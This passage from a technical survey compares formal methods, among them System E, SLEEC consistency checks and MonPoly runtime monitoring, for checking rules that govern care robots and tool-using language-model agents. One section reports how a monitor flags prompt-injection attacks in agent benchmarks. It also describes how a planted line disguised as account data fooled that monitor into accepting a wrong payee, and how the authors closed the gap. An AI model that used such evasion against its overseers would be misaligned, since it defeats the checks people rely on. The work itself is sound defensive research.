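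Contrary-to-duty rules fit this approach badly because of how it defines a vacuous conflict. If R1 forbids unapproved deletion at all times, no trace that obeys the rules contains an unapproved deletion. Nothing then triggers R2, so the checker reports R2 as faulty. The language allows an "otherwise" fallback, as in "report within 60 minutes, otherwise alert an officer", but only after a duty to do something. R1 is a prohibition, so "do not delete, otherwise report" is not a well-formed rule. The developer would have to leave R1 out when checking R2.

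The method has seen much more use than any program for E. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) covers nine systems, including care robots, a drone for diseased trees and a hospital triage assistant. Their 233 rules have 111 exceptions, so the method must handle exceptions well to be useful here. The checks found 62 faults, about one for every four rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) also reports 233 rules but only 40 faults, and does not explain the difference. The people who wrote the rules for the 2024 study also co-authored it, though they did not develop the method, so these figures may not carry over to outside users.

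Kolyakov and colleagues improved the explanations by hiding measurements unrelated to a conflict. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer all resolved faults faster with the new version. However, it also had autocomplete, which may explain some of the difference, and four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

An older program translates the rules into a timed process language and uses FDR, a model checker, to look for conflicts. It compares rules two at a time, whereas LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set together. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) adds a language model that helps users understand and repair the conflicts FDR finds.

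### Checking a run instead of the rules

The checks above examine the text of the rules, whereas a monitor checks what an agent did on one occasion. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied a monitor called MonPoly to recorded runs of language-model agents. They wrote the rules in a first-order temporal logic, which can state R2 in full: every file deleted without earlier approval must be reported within an hour. No program can decide for every such formula whether it is consistent, but evaluating one on a finite log is much easier.

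Their five general rules each require approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting something, moving money or sending data out. The rule about deletion is close to R1. They tested the rules on three collections of recorded runs:

| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
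| STAC | 347 of 483 attacks (71.8%) | none included |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

In AgentDojo, 52.4% of the successful attacks set off an alarm before the last harmful step, and another 17.7% did so only at that step. The rules also raised an alarm on nearly a third of harmless runs, which is too many for automatic blocking, though Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules usable for choosing which runs a person should review.

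They trace the false alarms to the records. AgentDojo gives the agent one user message and then lets it work alone, so nobody can approve anything. "No deletion without approval" then amounts to "no deletion", and a list of keywords would give the same verdicts. τ-bench, another collection, does include approvals, and in 52.5% of its 1,980 runs the user gives one before the agent changes anything. However, τ-bench has no labels for attacks, so they could not measure detection there.

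More specific rules did better. When the monitor flagged only bank transfers to payees absent from earlier account data, false alarms in the banking tasks fell from 44% to 24%, though detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. But an attacker who planted one line that looked like account data could make the monitor accept the wrong payee in 94% of the flagged runs. Restricting the monitor to account data from the agent's own lookups stopped the attack without lowering detection. None of the three collections records clock times, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test deadlines.

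A monitor cannot replace a check of the rules. When R2 and R5 both apply, every possible log contains a breach, so the monitor reports a violation by the agent even though the fault is in the rulebook. A log without alarms doesn't show that the rules are compatible, because a single run triggers few combinations of them. But checking the rules doesn't show whether the agent obeys them.

Engineers can also check a design before the system runs. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the care robot's designers let it finish its current task before it responds to a fall. The checker compares a diagram of this design with the rules and finds a case in which five minutes pass before the call, when the rules allow only four. Nobody has a comparable diagram of a language model's decisions, so the recorded runs are the main evidence for agents built on these models.

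### The case for and against E

| Method | What it offers beyond E | R2 and R5 when both apply | Difficulty | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System E | – | neither duty follows | coNP-complete | Köll's program, Isabelle/HOL |
| Constrained input/output logic | ranking of rules, list of all duties in force | two selections of rules | second level of the polynomial hierarchy | rio |
| Defeasible deontic logic | priorities, repair chains | neither duty follows until someone ranks the rules | linear | SPINdle |
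| Answer set programming with weak constraints | variables, priority levels | two cheapest solutions | a series of NP searches, after replacing variables | clingo |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | separate actual and ideal duties | both duties hold | decidable in one version | Isabelle/HOL |
| SLEEC checks | deadlines, ordered exceptions | reports a conflict, with an example | may not end | LEGOS-SLEEC |
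| Temporal monitoring | deadlines, variables, real behaviour | reports a breach whatever the agent does | always ends on a finite log | MonPoly |

The best argument for E is that it covers every situation at once and still handles rules about what to do after a violation. Input/output logic and defeasible logic handle R2 well, but someone has to describe the situation first. The SLEEC checks search all situations but reject R2 when R1 is in the same set. Carmo and Jones's logic does both, but it implies that the agent ought to delete a folder when deleting one file would be enough. E also lets R4 prevail during an outbreak without a ranking of rules, although it then follows that there ought to be no outbreak.

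The published rule sets for robots depend heavily on deadlines and exceptions, which counts against E. E cannot calculate with minutes, and a consistency check in E misses the conflict between R2 and R5. A SLEEC check reports that conflict and gives an example. The SLEEC checks have also been tried in nine case studies, while the published tests of Köll's program use only small formulas.

A developer whose rules contain both deadlines and contrary-to-duty rules could use the two methods in turn. The developer would first run the SLEEC checker on the timed rules, leaving out the prohibitions whose violation triggers other rules, and then add each combination of deadlines found impossible to E as a □ sentence. For the care robot, this sentence would be "if the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall, the robot cannot both call in time and observe the four-minute ban". The pair queries in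 E can then account for the clash without arithmetic.
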